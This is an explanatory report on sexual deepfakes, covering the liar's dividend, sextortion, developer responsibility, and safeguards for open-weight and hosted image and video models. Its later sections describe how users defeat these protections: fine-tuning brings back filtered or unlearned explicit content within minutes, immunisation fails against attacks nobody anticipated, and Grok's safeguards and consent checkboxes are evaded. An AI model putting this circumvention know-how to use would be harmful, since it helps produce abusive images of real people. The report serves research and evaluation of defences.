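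Participants rated the politicians' leadership at 4.39 and 4.07 on a seven-point scale after the false deepfake claim, compared with 2.97 and 3.01 after the apology. The false claim also made them more inclined to think the clip was manipulated. On a scale where 4 meant undecided, that rating rose from 4.09 to 5.21 for one politician and from 3.32 to 4.12 for the other. Even people who had read the first politician's apology for what was in the video were, on average, unsure whether it was real.

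This looks like a much bigger dividend than Schiff's team found for video, but nobody in the German experiment saw the clip without a response. An apology confirms that the politician was drunk, so some of the gap of about 1.2 points may reflect the harm done by apologizing rather than the benefit of lying. In the researchers' analysis, doubts about the video explained only about a sixth of the gap. Perhaps participants thought that someone who admits to being drunk at work is a poor leader.

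The experiments suggest that some people will doubt a genuine video if the person in it says it is fake, but that this doubt has so far done little to help that person. The experiments predate the video generators of 2025 and 2026, so the doubt may help more now. None of the experiments involved a private person or a sexual image.

### Who gains from deniability

Disbelief in genuine images and recordings helps both people who deserve it and people who don't. A woman whose former partner leaks a genuine nude can say it is fake. She has done nothing wrong, and the people who see it have no good reason to know whether it is real. But an official filmed taking a bribe can make the same claim, and so can a man whose partner recorded him threatening her.

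In the example with 10,000 people, more common fakes also shift suspicion from people who did the thing to people who didn't. When e rises from 0.01% to 1%, belief that each of the 50 people in genuine images did it falls from 98% to 34%. But convincing fakes of 95 innocent people are now in circulation, and belief that each of them did it rises from 5% to 34%. The total hardly changes, since 51 people at 98% and 145 people at 34% both come to about 50. Innocent people are safe again only when fakes are so common that an image proves nothing, and until then they are worse off than when fakes were rare.

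People in genuine images deserve that relief if the images show ordinary sex, because viewers lose nothing that matters when they stop believing them. But if the images show a crime, that disbelief deprives the public of evidence.

The victim of a leak may also get less from a denial than a politician does. She has to lie, perhaps to her family, about something the extorter may be able to prove. Even if people believe her, they can still look at her body. She has no party to rally behind her, and rallying support produced the only significant video result from Schiff's team. But her denial may last longer, because hardly anyone will investigate it, whereas journalists are likely to investigate a politician's.

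Lawyers have already tried this defence in court. *Liar's dividend*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, lists Tesla's lawyers, who argued that Elon Musk's past statements about self-driving cars might be deepfakes, and the lawyer of a man charged with taking a handgun to the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Courts can at least question witnesses and examine the original file. People have also argued publicly over whether sexual videos that supposedly showed a Malaysian deputy minister and a Brazilian governor were deepfakes. Such a dispute helps the person shown if the video is real and hurts them if it is fake. Schiff and colleagues warn that there may be no "truth-teller's dividend" for people who correctly call a video a deepfake, since an honest denial sounds the same as a dishonest one.

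### Whether extortion has fallen

Reported sextortion has risen in both the American and British counts as fakes have spread. So far, this is evidence against the strong form of the argument, that common fakes make blackmail impossible. It is less useful for judging the weaker form, because extorters may be threatening more people while earning less from each. Most cases also still involve genuine images, and some of the rise may reflect more victims reporting.

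A lawyer for domestic abuse victims told Knowable Magazine that "unsophisticated perpetrators no longer require nudes or a sex tape to threaten a victim". There may therefore be more threats, even if each one frightens people less.

A better test would track the share of targets who pay, and how much they pay, separately for real and fake images. If fakes weaken blackmail, payments over real images should fall as fakes become more common. No published figures seem to allow this comparison.

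If common fakes do weaken blackmail, people like the Singapore officials, who could compare their emails, will probably benefit well before teenagers do. A teenager with an hour to answer has no colleagues to check with and may not trust classmates to doubt the picture.

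## Is a cheap deepfake generator a dangerous tool?

People who misuse a deepfake generator are to blame for what they do with it. The argument that the generator is itself a dangerous tool, which its makers should restrict or withhold, needs five premises:

1. Deepfakes do grave harm.
2. The harm grows as deepfakes become more realistic and easier to make.
3. The maker of the tool can foresee the harm.
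4. The function that does the harm has few good uses.
5. Restricting the tool reduces the harm.

The evidence that deepfake generators increase harm by making fakes easier to produce is better than the evidence that they do so by making fakes more realistic. Kamachee and colleagues cite an estimate by ActiveFence, a company that sells content moderation, that online threads about making synthetic intimate images of private people rose by 400% between 2022 and 2023, just after good image generators became free. *The Deepfakes We Warned About Are Here* (2026), a blog post, argues that AI's main effect has been to make fakes cheap and easy to produce, more than to make them convincing. Realism matters a great deal for defamation, but much less when a boy humiliates a classmate in front of friends who know the image is fake.

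The first two premises are also true of phone cameras. Voyeurs use them, and a smaller, sharper camera lets a voyeur do more harm. But hardly anyone calls a phone a dangerous tool, because almost everything else people do with its camera is harmless. The argument therefore depends mainly on the last three premises, which fit some generators much better than others.

### Nudification tools, face-swappers and general models

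Nudification tools come closest to meeting all five premises. Their operators can foresee that customers will make nude images of women without their consent, since most operators advertise this use. An adult could use such a tool on their own picture or a willing partner's, but a willing adult can also pose for a photograph, so a ban would take little away from them. Only the fifth premise is doubtful, because there are 181 of these websites and closing one leaves the others available.

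The fourth premise doesn't hold for face-swapping software. Its only function is to put one person's face on another's body, which people do for jokes and film effects as well as abuse. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) lists fun and political satire as expected uses of face-swapping code, and contrasts it with DeepNude, the 2019 app that could only undress women. The makers of face-swapping software can still foresee the harm, since most deepfakes that people post are sexual. The better target for restrictions is the combination of a real face with a nude body. In the test of 155 face-swap services, 30% didn't comply with a request for that combination, which suggests that a service can offer face-swapping without it.

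Whether a general image or video model is a dangerous tool depends on how one describes its function. Generating pictures has many good uses, but very few remain if the function is described as generating a realistic sexual image of a particular person from their holiday photo. But Kamachee and colleagues point out that a model needs the same or very similar capabilities to make consensual sexual images as to make abusive ones, and nothing in a picture shows whether the person in it agreed.

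The third premise has become much easier to establish for these models since 2022. The first developer to publish a capable image model might have underestimated how people would use it, but a developer who publishes a video model now knows what happened with Stable Diffusion. Kamachee's team says that developers foreseeably contribute to harm they could have reduced when they train a photorealistic video model without effectively filtering out sexual material, skip adequate safeguards after training, and then publish the weights. The team doesn't conclude that every release of a video model is reckless. Under its standard, releasing a similar model could be defensible if the developer had taken those precautions.

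### Harm compared with what

People were faking nudes in Photoshop long before they had AI, so some of the harm people do with a new generator would have happened without it. A tool's marginal risk is the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) propose a six-step test of marginal risk for open-weight models and apply it to altered intimate images.

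| Step | Kapoor and colleagues' answer for altered intimate images |
|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Individuals and online groups make sexual images of people they know and of public figures |
| Existing risk | People already used Photoshop and face-swapping, and a Telegram bot had produced over 100,000 sexualised images of women by 2020 |
| Existing defences | Platforms can remove the images, and a non-profit coordinates removal, but the software is already widespread |
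| Evidence of marginal risk | Users can fine-tune open-weight models to depict a particular person, non-experts can then use the result, and users can easily get around the safeguards |
| Ease of defence | Many of the models run on an iPhone or MacBook, so stopping their spread is generally not feasible, but a crackdown on versions tailored for abuse is |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | People will keep misusing the models already released, even if later ones are safer |

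They conclude that open-weight models pose "considerable marginal risk" here, but they judged the marginal risk low for finding software vulnerabilities. They also found that six of seven earlier studies of misuse had left parts of the analysis incomplete. Several of them worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta, Hugging Face and GitHub. Their warning about intimate images is therefore more persuasive than the same warning from longtime critics of open models.

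A deepfake tool can add harm even when people would otherwise have made fakes with Photoshop, because it makes those fakes more convincing. In the earlier blackmail example, releasing a crude fake did $2,800 of expected damage and releasing a convincing one did $8,400. Suppose people use a new tool to make and release 300 convincing fakes, and would otherwise have released 200 crude ones. The 100 additional fakes do $840,000 of expected damage. The other 200 each do $5,600 more than the crude versions would have, or $1.12 million altogether. More than half of the harm the tool adds comes from fakes of people who would have been victims without it.

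The result of the test also depends on which existing tools are used for comparison. A good open-weight model in 2026 adds a lot compared with Photoshop, but almost nothing compared with equally good open-weight models that people can already download. If ten developers each release such a model, each can truthfully say that the other nine models would have done the same damage without theirs. Each release therefore looks harmless when judged alone, even though the ten together account for the whole problem.

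Improving a model has a different effect from making it cheaper. Stable Diffusion had already been free for two years when the release of Flux set off the jump in celebrity adapters, so the people making these adapters evidently didn't think the older models were good enough.

Kapoor and colleagues also warn against assuming that a closed model is safe. According to an analysis that Kamachee and colleagues cite, users of Grok, a hosted service, were generating up to 7,751 sexualised images an hour in January 2026. But the owner of a hosted model can in principle stop misuse after discovering it, whereas nobody can take back weights that people have downloaded.

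### "You can't blame the paint manufacturer"

Many developers think responsibility lies with the user. In *Limits and Possibilities for "Ethical AI" in Open Source*, Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022) interviewed 11 people who built, supported or used an open-source face-swapping program. One compared the program to paint, saying the manufacturer isn't to blame for an offensive picture, and thought it would be ridiculous to blame Photoshop when someone pastes a face onto another body.

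The project's leaders cared how people used the program and had published a statement against making deepfakes of people without their consent. But they thought they could control very little, partly because they had released the program under the GNU General Public License. This licence lets anyone use the code for any purpose, and anyone who publishes a modified version must do so on the same terms. "There is no takesies-backsies," one participant said. The researchers point out that one leader who regretted this lack of control had helped choose the licence.

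The leaders had discussed adding a watermark or a filter against pornography. Many participants saw no point, because anyone could delete either one from the code. One leader feared that a filter would drive users to "fork" the project (copy the code and develop their own version) and end up in a community with no rules. Others thought stopping work would change nothing because someone else would build the same thing.

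The leaders could still choose whom to help. They banned people who asked for advice on making pornography, and several considered this the only real control they had. It probably helped more than it might seem, since many people on MrDeepFakes needed help. But one leader sometimes saw from crash reports that people were using the program for pornography anyway. He tried not to read those details, since he couldn't stop these users and the reports helped him improve the software.

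One participant disagreed that restrictions were useless. He said people who want abusive pornography "just want the end result", so a built-in restriction would stop many of them, even though very good programmers could remove it. Other participants were reassured by how hard it was to make a convincing deepfake, but the project's leaders were working to make deepfakes easier to produce and more realistic.

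Eleven volunteers from one project can't represent open-source developers in general, and Widder and colleagues chose the project because its members were unusually willing to discuss ethics. Less scrupulous developers presumably do less to prevent misuse. The interviews are most useful as a record of the developers' reasoning. The developers were right that they couldn't control every copy, but it doesn't follow that trying was pointless, as most of them concluded.

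The paint comparison works for a general model but not for a nudification tool, which is more like a kit for forging one particular signature. A user can be entirely responsible for making an image and the developer still careless for publishing a tool that made it easy, so the comparison is also wrong to imply that more blame for the user means less for the developer. Holding only users responsible works badly when the user is anonymous, in another country or 14 years old.

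Both users and makers of deepfake tools are now being sued in American courts. xAI, the company behind Grok, has begun suing users who it says evaded Grok's safeguards to make sexual images of people without their consent, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Huo (2026), in *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material*, reports that xAI and Stability AI, the developer of Stable Diffusion, are being sued by plaintiffs who allege that people used the companies' tools to make sexual images of them as children.

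### Models that are already public

Open-weight models that can produce convincing sexual deepfakes are already on thousands of computers, so if one developer adds safeguards, users can turn to a model without them. Kamachee and colleagues call this the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument against safeguards. They reply that safeguards can prevent harm without stopping everyone, and that many of the people who make these images are minors with little technical skill. They also think the argument gives every developer an excuse to wait for the others.

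Their main evidence is an analogy with piracy. Anyone who looks hard enough can find pirated films and music, yet research they cite found that removing links to pirated copies from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%. Some casual pirates bought legal copies, although determined ones kept pirating.

The analogy supports the point that many people take whatever is easiest, but it is a weaker guide to how much harm friction would prevent. The study measured sales, and a 12% rise in sales isn't a 12% fall in piracy. If people pirated 300 copies for every 100 they bought, 12 extra sales would account for only 4% of the piracy. Piracy could have fallen by more than that, because some people may have given up on pirating without buying anything.

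Pirates also have a lawful alternative, which is to pay for the film. Someone who wants a fake nude of a particular colleague has no lawful way to get one, so they might search harder than a pirate would, or drop the idea. Friction should work better against deepfakes in one respect, because a deepfake of a private person has to be made to order, whereas one pirate's upload can supply millions of people. That advantage disappears when a skilled person automates the work and sells it to others, as the operators of nudification tools do.

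### Who gives up when the tool is harder to use

Suppose 100,000 people would use a one-click tool, but only 2% would persist with one that takes a few days to set up and learn. If no other one-click tool is available, 98,000 people give up. But the remaining 2,000 may do far more harm on average. Suppose 50 of them are organised extortionists who each threaten 1,000 people with fakes, while everyone else makes a fake of one person.

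| | One-click tool | Harder tool | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 100,000 | 2,000 | 98% |
| Casual users' victims | 99,950 | 1,950 | 98% |
| Extorters' victims | 50,000 | 50,000 | 0% |
| All victims | 149,950 | 51,950 | 65% |

If each extorter threatened 10,000 people instead, the total number of victims would fall by only 16%. Friction therefore does little to protect people from organised blackmail, though it is a good way to protect them from their classmates.

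The extorters persist because they can learn the tool once and use it on many victims. If setting up the harder tool takes $500 worth of somebody's time, a boy who wants one picture spends all of that time on it, while an extorter with 10,000 targets spends 5 cents' worth on each. In the earlier example, where the extorter demands $300, this would raise the cost of a fake from 10 cents to 15, and the extorter would break even if one target in 2,000 paid instead of one in 3,000. An obstacle that extorters have to overcome again for every image, such as a limit on how many images one account can make, would slow them down more.

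Nobody seems to have measured the real share of people who persist. The many requests for help on MrDeepFakes suggest that difficulty does hinder people, but the share who persist is probably higher where someone will teach them, as the "educators" on 4chan do. The 2% could also include people other than extorters, such as a man obsessed with a former partner, who may be as patient as any criminal group.

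### Election fakes that didn't need AI

Sceptics suggest that people may overestimate the danger of deepfakes, because the technology is widely available and seems to have done little damage. Hostile governments have had the means and the motive to flood elections with convincing fakes, yet few seem to have gone viral.

The best evidence for this view comes from the 2024 elections. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who also worked on the marginal-risk paper, examined 78 uses of AI that WIRED had collected from elections around the world. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. In one, a candidate with laryngitis used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters. For each of the other 39, they estimated the cost of making something similar without AI, for instance by hiring a voice actor or a Photoshop expert,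 and found it was never more than a few hundred dollars.

In a count of known misinformation about the American election, fakes made without AI also outnumbered those made with it by seven to one. Kapoor and Narayanan think that political lies succeed when people already want to believe them, and that cheaper production does little to make more people want to. Schneier, in *Deepfakes and the 2024 US Election*, agrees and adds that people share such material partly as a social signal.

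Very little of this applies to private victims. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge this for intimate images, which they list among the real dangers of AI but leave out of their analysis. They also leave out financial scams. A few hundred dollars is a small expense for a political campaign, but it is a lot for a teenager and more than an extorter who earns an average of $3 per target could profitably spend on each one. Law360's *Pa. School, AI Cos. Sued Over Deepfakes Of Female Students* describes a lawsuit in which families allege that boys at a Pennsylvania private school made hundreds of sexual deepfakes of at least 59 girls. If there were 300 images, they would have cost about $6,000 at the $20 per image that one website charged for human work. At the average automated price they would have cost $93, which the boys might have been able to afford.

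The political argument also depends on the assumption that reaching an audience is the hard part. A fake of a president has to compete for the attention of millions of people who already have opinions about him, but a fake of a teacher only has to reach the parents' group chat. A blackmailer's fake may only have to reach the victim. Neither of these will show up in a search for viral deepfakes. Most deepfakes in circulation are sexual, so sceptics who look for them in election coverage will miss most of them.

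*Generative Propaganda* (2025) offers another explanation for why deceptive political fakes are scarce. It reports that influencers, political consultants and other creators usually make their use of AI obvious, or use it for promotion, because deceiving people could get them sued or damage their reputations. If that is right, these risks have kept deceptive political fakes scarce, and the cost of making them had little to do with it. An anonymous extorter in another country has much less to lose. A schoolboy could be expelled, but he may not think of that, and his friends may admire him for the image.

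The sceptical evidence does hold for one kind of private case. Someone who wants to ruin a particular person, such as a rival in a custody dispute, might pay a few hundred dollars for a good conventional fake. AI adds less here than it does for someone who wants to make fakes of a whole class or threaten ten thousand strangers.

### Satire, consent and open models

The free-speech objection is strongest when lawmakers ban a tool outright instead of punishing what people do with it. Minnesota tried this with a law that took effect on 1 August 2026. It forbids website operators, software developers and others from letting users create realistic images of an identifiable person that reveal an intimate body part not shown in the original photo. Companies could face penalties of up to $500,000, according to *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).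 xAI sued on free-speech grounds, and the US Justice Department backed the challenge, according to *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026).

Techdirt's *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit* (2026) sides with xAI, though it says people should shun nudification. American courts generally uphold a law that restricts speech based on its content only if the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. In 2020, Minnesota's Supreme Court upheld an older state law against distributing private sexual images because it was narrow and had clear exemptions. Techdirt argues that the new law is far too broad to pass the same test. A ban on the tool covers images that nobody distributes, and the wording above could also cover people who alter pictures of themselves.

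The courts haven't settled the question. In September a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued, finding that the balance of interests "weighs heavily in favor of the state", according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. He also said xAI had waited too long to ask. In October an appeals court put the law on hold in a single sentence, without giving reasons.

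Even if Techdirt is right about the law, its objection doesn't justify every use of the tool. Satirists need to be able to put a politician's face in an absurd scene, and one of Widder's interviewees had put Joe Biden's in an internet meme. But they very rarely need a realistic nude of a private individual. Consenting adults have a better claim to the sexual function. Kamachee and colleagues accept that sexual image generators could have ethical uses and think some courts would protect consensual nudification as speech. A developer who removes the function takes it away from these adults too. That is a real loss, but they can make sexual images of themselves in other ways, while the person in a non-consensual deepfake had no choice.

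Restricting open-weight models in general would sacrifice much more. Kapoor and colleagues point out that researchers can study these models without a company's permission, hospitals can run them without sending patients' data elsewhere, and a few large firms don't get to decide alone which requests everyone's software will block. They acknowledge that nobody has properly measured the economic benefits. Their test also doesn't weigh benefits against marginal risk, so a model could add considerable harm and still be worth releasing.

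But a developer can keep most of these benefits while making sexual deepfakes harder to produce, because a hospital doesn't need a model that is good at generating nudes. Kamachee's team also values open models and argues for safeguards instead of a ban. Kapoor's group considers it hard or impossible for open developers to take responsibility for everything people later do with their models, since the developers can't see or stop those uses. Developers can control how they train a model and whether they publish it, so any duty on them has to apply before release.

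## Safeguards built into the model

A safeguard for an open-weight model has to be in place before release and keep working however users modify the files. The filter on the first Stable Diffusion did not meet this requirement. It was a separate classifier that checked each finished image, so users could switch it off without degrading the model, which could still generate nude images.

Longer-lasting protection has to change what the model can do. The developer can leave explicit pictures out of the training data, or train the finished model further so that it stops producing them. Both are harder to undo than a filter, but users can still fine-tune the model to produce explicit pictures, so the strength of the protection depends on how much work that takes.

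### Three generations of Stable Diffusion

Stability AI's models provide the best-known evidence on filtering. The company trained Stable Diffusion 1.x, released from August to October 2022, on LAION-5B, a vast and barely curated collection of captioned web images. For version 2.0, released that November, it first removed adult images with LAION's filter. Users complained, and the company appears to have gone back to training on explicit images for Stable Diffusion XL in July 2023, though it gave no details in its technical report.

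Kamachee and colleagues compared the three generations on Civitai by searching for images using three explicit terms and counting the fine-tuned models with an explicit tag.

| | Version 1.x | Version 2.x (filtered) | XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search hits for explicit content | over 179,000 | 128 | over 300,000 |
| Explicit fine-tuned models | 37,075 | 186 | 19,015 |
| Explicit models per 100 others | 49 | 20 | 69 |

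Civitai stops counting at 100,000 hits per search, so the real gap is probably larger. But people avoided version 2.x for almost everything. The last row implies about 930 fine-tuned models of version 2.x that weren't explicit, compared with about 76,000 for version 1.x. Version 2.x had 99.5% fewer explicit models and almost 99% fewer others. The ratio of explicit models to others was about 59% lower, which may be a fairer measure of the filter's effect. That figure could be too low, because some people probably abandoned the model over its failure with nudes. One Reddit user gave that reason.

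Stability AI changed other things at the same time. Version 2.x had a new text encoder, the part that turns a written description into numbers for the model, and users found this version worse at depicting celebrities and imitating artists' styles. Poor likenesses of celebrities would put off people who make deepfakes, regardless of how well the model could depict nudity. Kamachee's team acknowledges that changes in the model's design or in users' preferences may explain part of the difference.

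Anyone who disliked version 2.x could also keep using version 1.x, which was free and already on their computer. The 128 hits show that people who wanted explicit images chose another model, but not that people made fewer such images.

The counts include cartoons and images of people who don't exist, and they don't show how many of the images depicted real people. Looking for abusive images directly would have raised legal and ethical problems, so Kamachee's team assumed that the models people use most for explicit content are also the ones they use most for deepfakes. That seems reasonable, because both require much the same ability.

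Alibaba's video model Wan 2.x is a counterexample. Alibaba reported scoring all its training data for explicit content and filtering it. Yet among ten popular open-weight video models, Wan accounted for 40% of search hits in explicit Reddit forums, compared with 16% in ordinary ones. It also accounted for 62% of the explicit video models on Civitai and an archive of Civitai models. Alibaba described the filter in a single sentence and didn't answer the researchers' questions, so outsiders can't tell whether it removed most explicit material or only the most extreme. Even a thorough filter might have failed, because Wan was good enough at everything else to be worth fine-tuning for explicit content.

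### How much filtering removes

An experiment can avoid these confounders by changing only the training data. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same image model several times with different shares of unsafe pictures, which included violence, weapons and hate as well as sex. They then tested each version on 10,000 prompts, 90% of them written to elicit unsafe images.

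When 1.2% of the training pictures were unsafe, 20.6% of the model's outputs were unsafe. Removing all the unsafe pictures lowered that rate to 16.6%, and increasing their share to 9.6% raised it to 26.4%. Filtering did not measurably reduce image quality. With innocent prompts, every version produced about 1% unsafe images, so ordinary users would hardly have noticed the difference.

Filtering removed only about a fifth of the unsafe output. Friedrich's team tried a stricter filter, dropping every picture that any of four classifiers flagged, but 13.6% of outputs were still unsafe. The researchers suspect that the model assembles unsafe scenes from harmless parts. When they fine-tuned the fully filtered model on a small set of safe photographs, its unsafe output rose by 8.7 percentage points, more than twice the reduction from filtering.

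These results are much less dramatic than the Stable Diffusion figures, partly because they cover many kinds of harm and partly because search hits measure which model people choose. If two models are free and one is moderately better at generating nudes, nearly everyone who wants nudes will pick that one.

### What a filter misses and what users can put back

A filter also has to find the pictures it is supposed to remove. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) tested a proposal from child-safety organisations to remove pictures of children from any training data that includes adult sexual content, so that a model can't combine the two. Testing this directly would be illegal and unethical, so the researchers used a harmless substitute, a child wearing glasses.

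The best of more than 20 detection methods found 94% of the pictures of children, and wrongly flagged 35% of the pictures without any. In a dataset of billions, the missing 6% would amount to millions of pictures. Models trained on the filtered data could still produce the substitute image. If each attempt succeeds with probability r, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

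At most 12 attempts gave a 95% chance of success, so more than a fifth of attempts must have worked. If a filter cut that success rate to 1%, a user would need only 299 attempts for the same 95% chance, or about 50 minutes at ten seconds an image. The operator of a hosted service might notice 299 such requests from one person, but nobody monitors a model running on a home computer.

Fine-tuning the filtered models for about 16 minutes on one graphics card removed nearly all the remaining protection. To test whether a perfect filter would do better, Creţu's team used an older Stable Diffusion model and a Pokémon character that first appeared after the model's release, so the training data could not have contained it. No prompt produced the character, but after the team fine-tuned the model on 200 pictures, 87 of 100 attempts produced it wearing glasses. The team concludes that this kind of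 filtering gives limited protection to closed models and none to open ones.

"None" may be too strong for adult deepfakes, because the researchers acknowledge that a sexual scene is much more complex than glasses and could take more pictures and more training to restore convincingly. Filtering out people's faces would do little to prevent deepfakes, because the user supplies the likeness. Once the researchers had fine-tuned a model on photographs of a particular person, filtering made no significant difference. A developer who wants to prevent deepfakes therefore has to filter out the sexual content, which Creţu's team considers harder to define.

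Filtering had side effects that mostly didn't show up in the usual quality scores. One filtered model drew playgrounds poorly, probably because filtering out pictures of children had removed most of its playground pictures. Both filtered models drew older women when prompted for a mother. A nudity filter might similarly degrade images of classical sculpture, medical illustration or swimwear, in addition to restricting nude images for consenting adults.

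### Suppressing a concept after training

Retraining a large model on cleaner data is expensive, and *eval-unlearn* (2026), which introduces tests for the alternatives, describes it as often ineffective because models combine concepts they have learned. The cheaper option is unlearning, in which the developer edits a finished model to suppress one concept. In a typical method, the developer enters prompts that name the concept and adjusts the parameters until the model responds as if the prompt hadn't mentioned it. A model that has unlearned Van Gogh's style can still paint a cat on request, but not in his style. Other methods steer the model while it runs, without changing its parameters. These do little for an open-weight model because users can remove the steering as easily as a filter.

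*Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) explains that edits to remove a concept from a model are only approximate, and that developers check them by trying prompts. An untested prompt may still bring the concept back.

The knowledge is also often still inside the model. Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025), in *GIFT*, explain this with an inequality from information theory:

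I(x; z) ≥ I(x; y).

Here x is an unwanted picture together with its description, z is the model's internal representation of it, and y is the output. I measures how much information one variable contains about another. The output can't contain more information about the picture than the internal representation does, but it can contain much less. A developer who trains only on the output can make y appear free of the picture while z keeps nearly all the information about it. Fine-tuning then only has to restore the step from z to y.

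People can even undo unlearning by accident. According to *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026), suppressed concepts come back after fine-tuning on unrelated pictures. Someone who adapts a model to draw furniture could restore its ability to draw nudes without meaning to, and then share the model.

### Making the concept harder to relearn

Researchers have responded with immunisation, which means training a model before release so that later attempts to teach it a particular concept fail. GIFT, the method that Abdalla's team developed, alternates between two kinds of training step. One uses ordinary pictures and keeps the model good at them. The other uses unwanted pictures and adjusts the parameters to reduce

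L = L_max + βL_noise.

L_max falls as the model gets worse at reconstructing the unwanted pictures. L_noise falls as the model's internal representations of those pictures come to resemble random noise, and is meant to destroy the information that ordinary unlearning leaves behind. β sets the balance between the two terms.

The team tested GIFT on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 40 explicit pictures, using some for immunisation and the rest for a simulated attack. They checked the results after 500, 1,000 and 2,500 steps of fine-tuning. A model with ordinary unlearning soon produced explicit images again. An older immunisation method prevented this but left the model poor at learning anything else. The GIFT model gave noisy or failed pictures when asked for explicit ones and could still learn harmless subjects.

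The test ended at 2,500 steps, so GIFT may withstand more. But Creţu's team ran 5,000 steps in 16 minutes, and at that speed an attacker would finish 2,500 in about eight. The attack also used at most a few dozen pictures, while people who make explicit models can collect thousands. Abdalla and colleagues immunised against only one concept at a time, and they warn that the method may spoil harmless pictures that look similar to the unwanted ones.

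A later paper, *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), found that four other immunisation methods weakened substantially, and sometimes failed completely, when the attacker fine-tuned in ways the defender hadn't anticipated. The tests didn't include GIFT, and the image generators had to relearn painting styles, not explicit content. But GIFT's developers also chose the attacks in their own tests, so its resistance to attacks they didn't anticipate is unknown.

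In *Beyond User-Side Defenses*, Kang, Park and Ahn (2026) tried protecting particular photographs instead. Some people already run their pictures through software that adds a faint pattern to disrupt AI editing. Kang's team trained an open-weight model to output useless patterns when given such pictures. An attacker could remove an ordinary version of this protection by retraining the model for one pass through a small set of pictures, but the hardened version still worked after 20 passes.

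The hardening made the model less faithful with all pictures, including those of people who had never asked for protection. Its error in reconstructing an ordinary image roughly tripled. Kang and colleagues call the result "a delay on a single consumer GPU, not security". The hardening would also protect only photographs treated before they were posted, so it would do nothing for pictures already online.

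### Testing the model that users will have

Testers can assess a hosted model by entering prompts and checking the outputs, because that is all most users can do. For an open-weight model, this tests only the version the developer released. Much of the abuse comes from fine-tuned versions, so Kamachee's team argues that a developer has to fine-tune the model on explicit material, as an abuser would, and test the result. A clean result on the original model means very little if a few minutes of training restores what the developer removed.

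Such a test needs a pass mark, and Creţu and colleagues suggest that adapting a protected open-weight model should take about as much effort as training one from scratch. Training the first Stable Diffusion models took tens of thousands of hours of graphics-card time. No method in these studies comes close to that standard. A lower one could still be useful, for instance that a new model should be no easier to turn into a deepfake generator than the models people can already download.

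Some tests would be illegal. In the United States, even trying to generate sexual images of children is a crime, whatever the purpose. Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation without Generation*, avoid this by running random noise through a model with an adapter attached and recording its internal activity without producing a picture. A classifier then compares the activity with patterns from known adapters. It reliably separated harmful adapters from harmless ones, including some collected from public platforms. The method can help platforms screen uploads by showing what an adapter has been trained to do, but it doesn't measure how easily someone could train a harmful one.

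A developer can also release a model in stages, first to a limited group or through a hosted service, and release the weights only later. The developer can then watch how people use the model and what they fine-tune it to do, and fix problems while there is still only one copy. Staging helps only if someone looks for the right problem. Stability AI ran a beta test before releasing Stable Diffusion but did not report checking whether people could use it for sexual deepfakes. Testing and staging remove no functions for legitimate users, but they delay access and burden a university group more than a large company.

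Kamachee and colleagues looked for these measures in the reports and licences of the same ten video models, and wrote to all the developers. Only the CogVideoX developers sent a reply, which was brief.

| Measure | Developers who reported it |
|---|---|
| Filtering explicit training data | 2 of 10, one only by email |
| Unlearning or resistance to tampering | 0 |
| Testing for explicit output | 2, one only by email |
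| Testing after fine-tuning | 0 |
| Staged release | 0 |
| Licence that forbids non-consensual intimate images | 5 |

The most common measure was the licence, which takes almost no effort to write but is nearly impossible for a developer to enforce. The researchers read only English-language material, and developers may have done more than they published, so a count of zero doesn't mean that nobody ran such tests.

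The safeguards developers reported also didn't predict how people used the models. Mochi 1's makers reported none of the six measures, yet among search hits for models, its share of the explicit ones was only about a twentieth of its share of the ordinary ones. Wan's makers reported filtering, but their model was among the most popular for explicit use. Quality, speed and fashion may affect how people use a model more than a weak safeguard does.

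### Who would still get through

Filtering and unlearning can stop someone who uses the model as the developer released it and gives up when it fails. Many teenagers would probably give up, but most of them use a website or download a version that someone else has already altered. A safeguard therefore protects their classmates only if it also stops the person who altered the model.

Suppose immunisation raises the work of making a version of the model that generates explicit images from one hour to 100. If one volunteer does it and 10,000 people download the result, the extra work comes to about 36 seconds per user. Extorters can also download the altered model, or pay a nudification site that runs it. Tamper resistance would therefore have to defeat the most patient volunteer, unless platforms refuse to host the altered model.

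A safeguard that fails to prevent explicit images may still make them less realistic. If people can restore a filtered model's ability to generate nudes but the bodies look wrong, fewer viewers will believe the images are real. In the earlier blackmail example, a crude fake did only a third as much expected damage as a convincing one. But none of these studies measured how convincing a restored model's explicit images were.

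## Safeguards in hosted services

A hosted service can block a deepfake without changing what its model can generate, and users can't remove its checks. The protection therefore depends on how well the provider builds those checks and how much business it is willing to turn away.

### From sign-up to removal

Providers can ask for a phone number or payment card when users sign up, limit how many images each account makes, and ban people who break the rules. These checks fail when banned users can open new accounts, and providers that want to grow have a reason to keep sign-up easy.

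A hosted service can also check the uploaded photo, using software to detect a face, estimate whether the person is a child, and compare the file with lists of known abuse images. Checking faces against a list of famous people can protect actors and politicians, but not private individuals such as a classmate. Age estimates are unreliable for people close to 18, and an ordinary photo doesn't show whether the person in it is the one uploading it.

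The provider can ask whether the person depicted has consented, usually through a checkbox or a clause in the terms of use. A user can easily get past either by lying.

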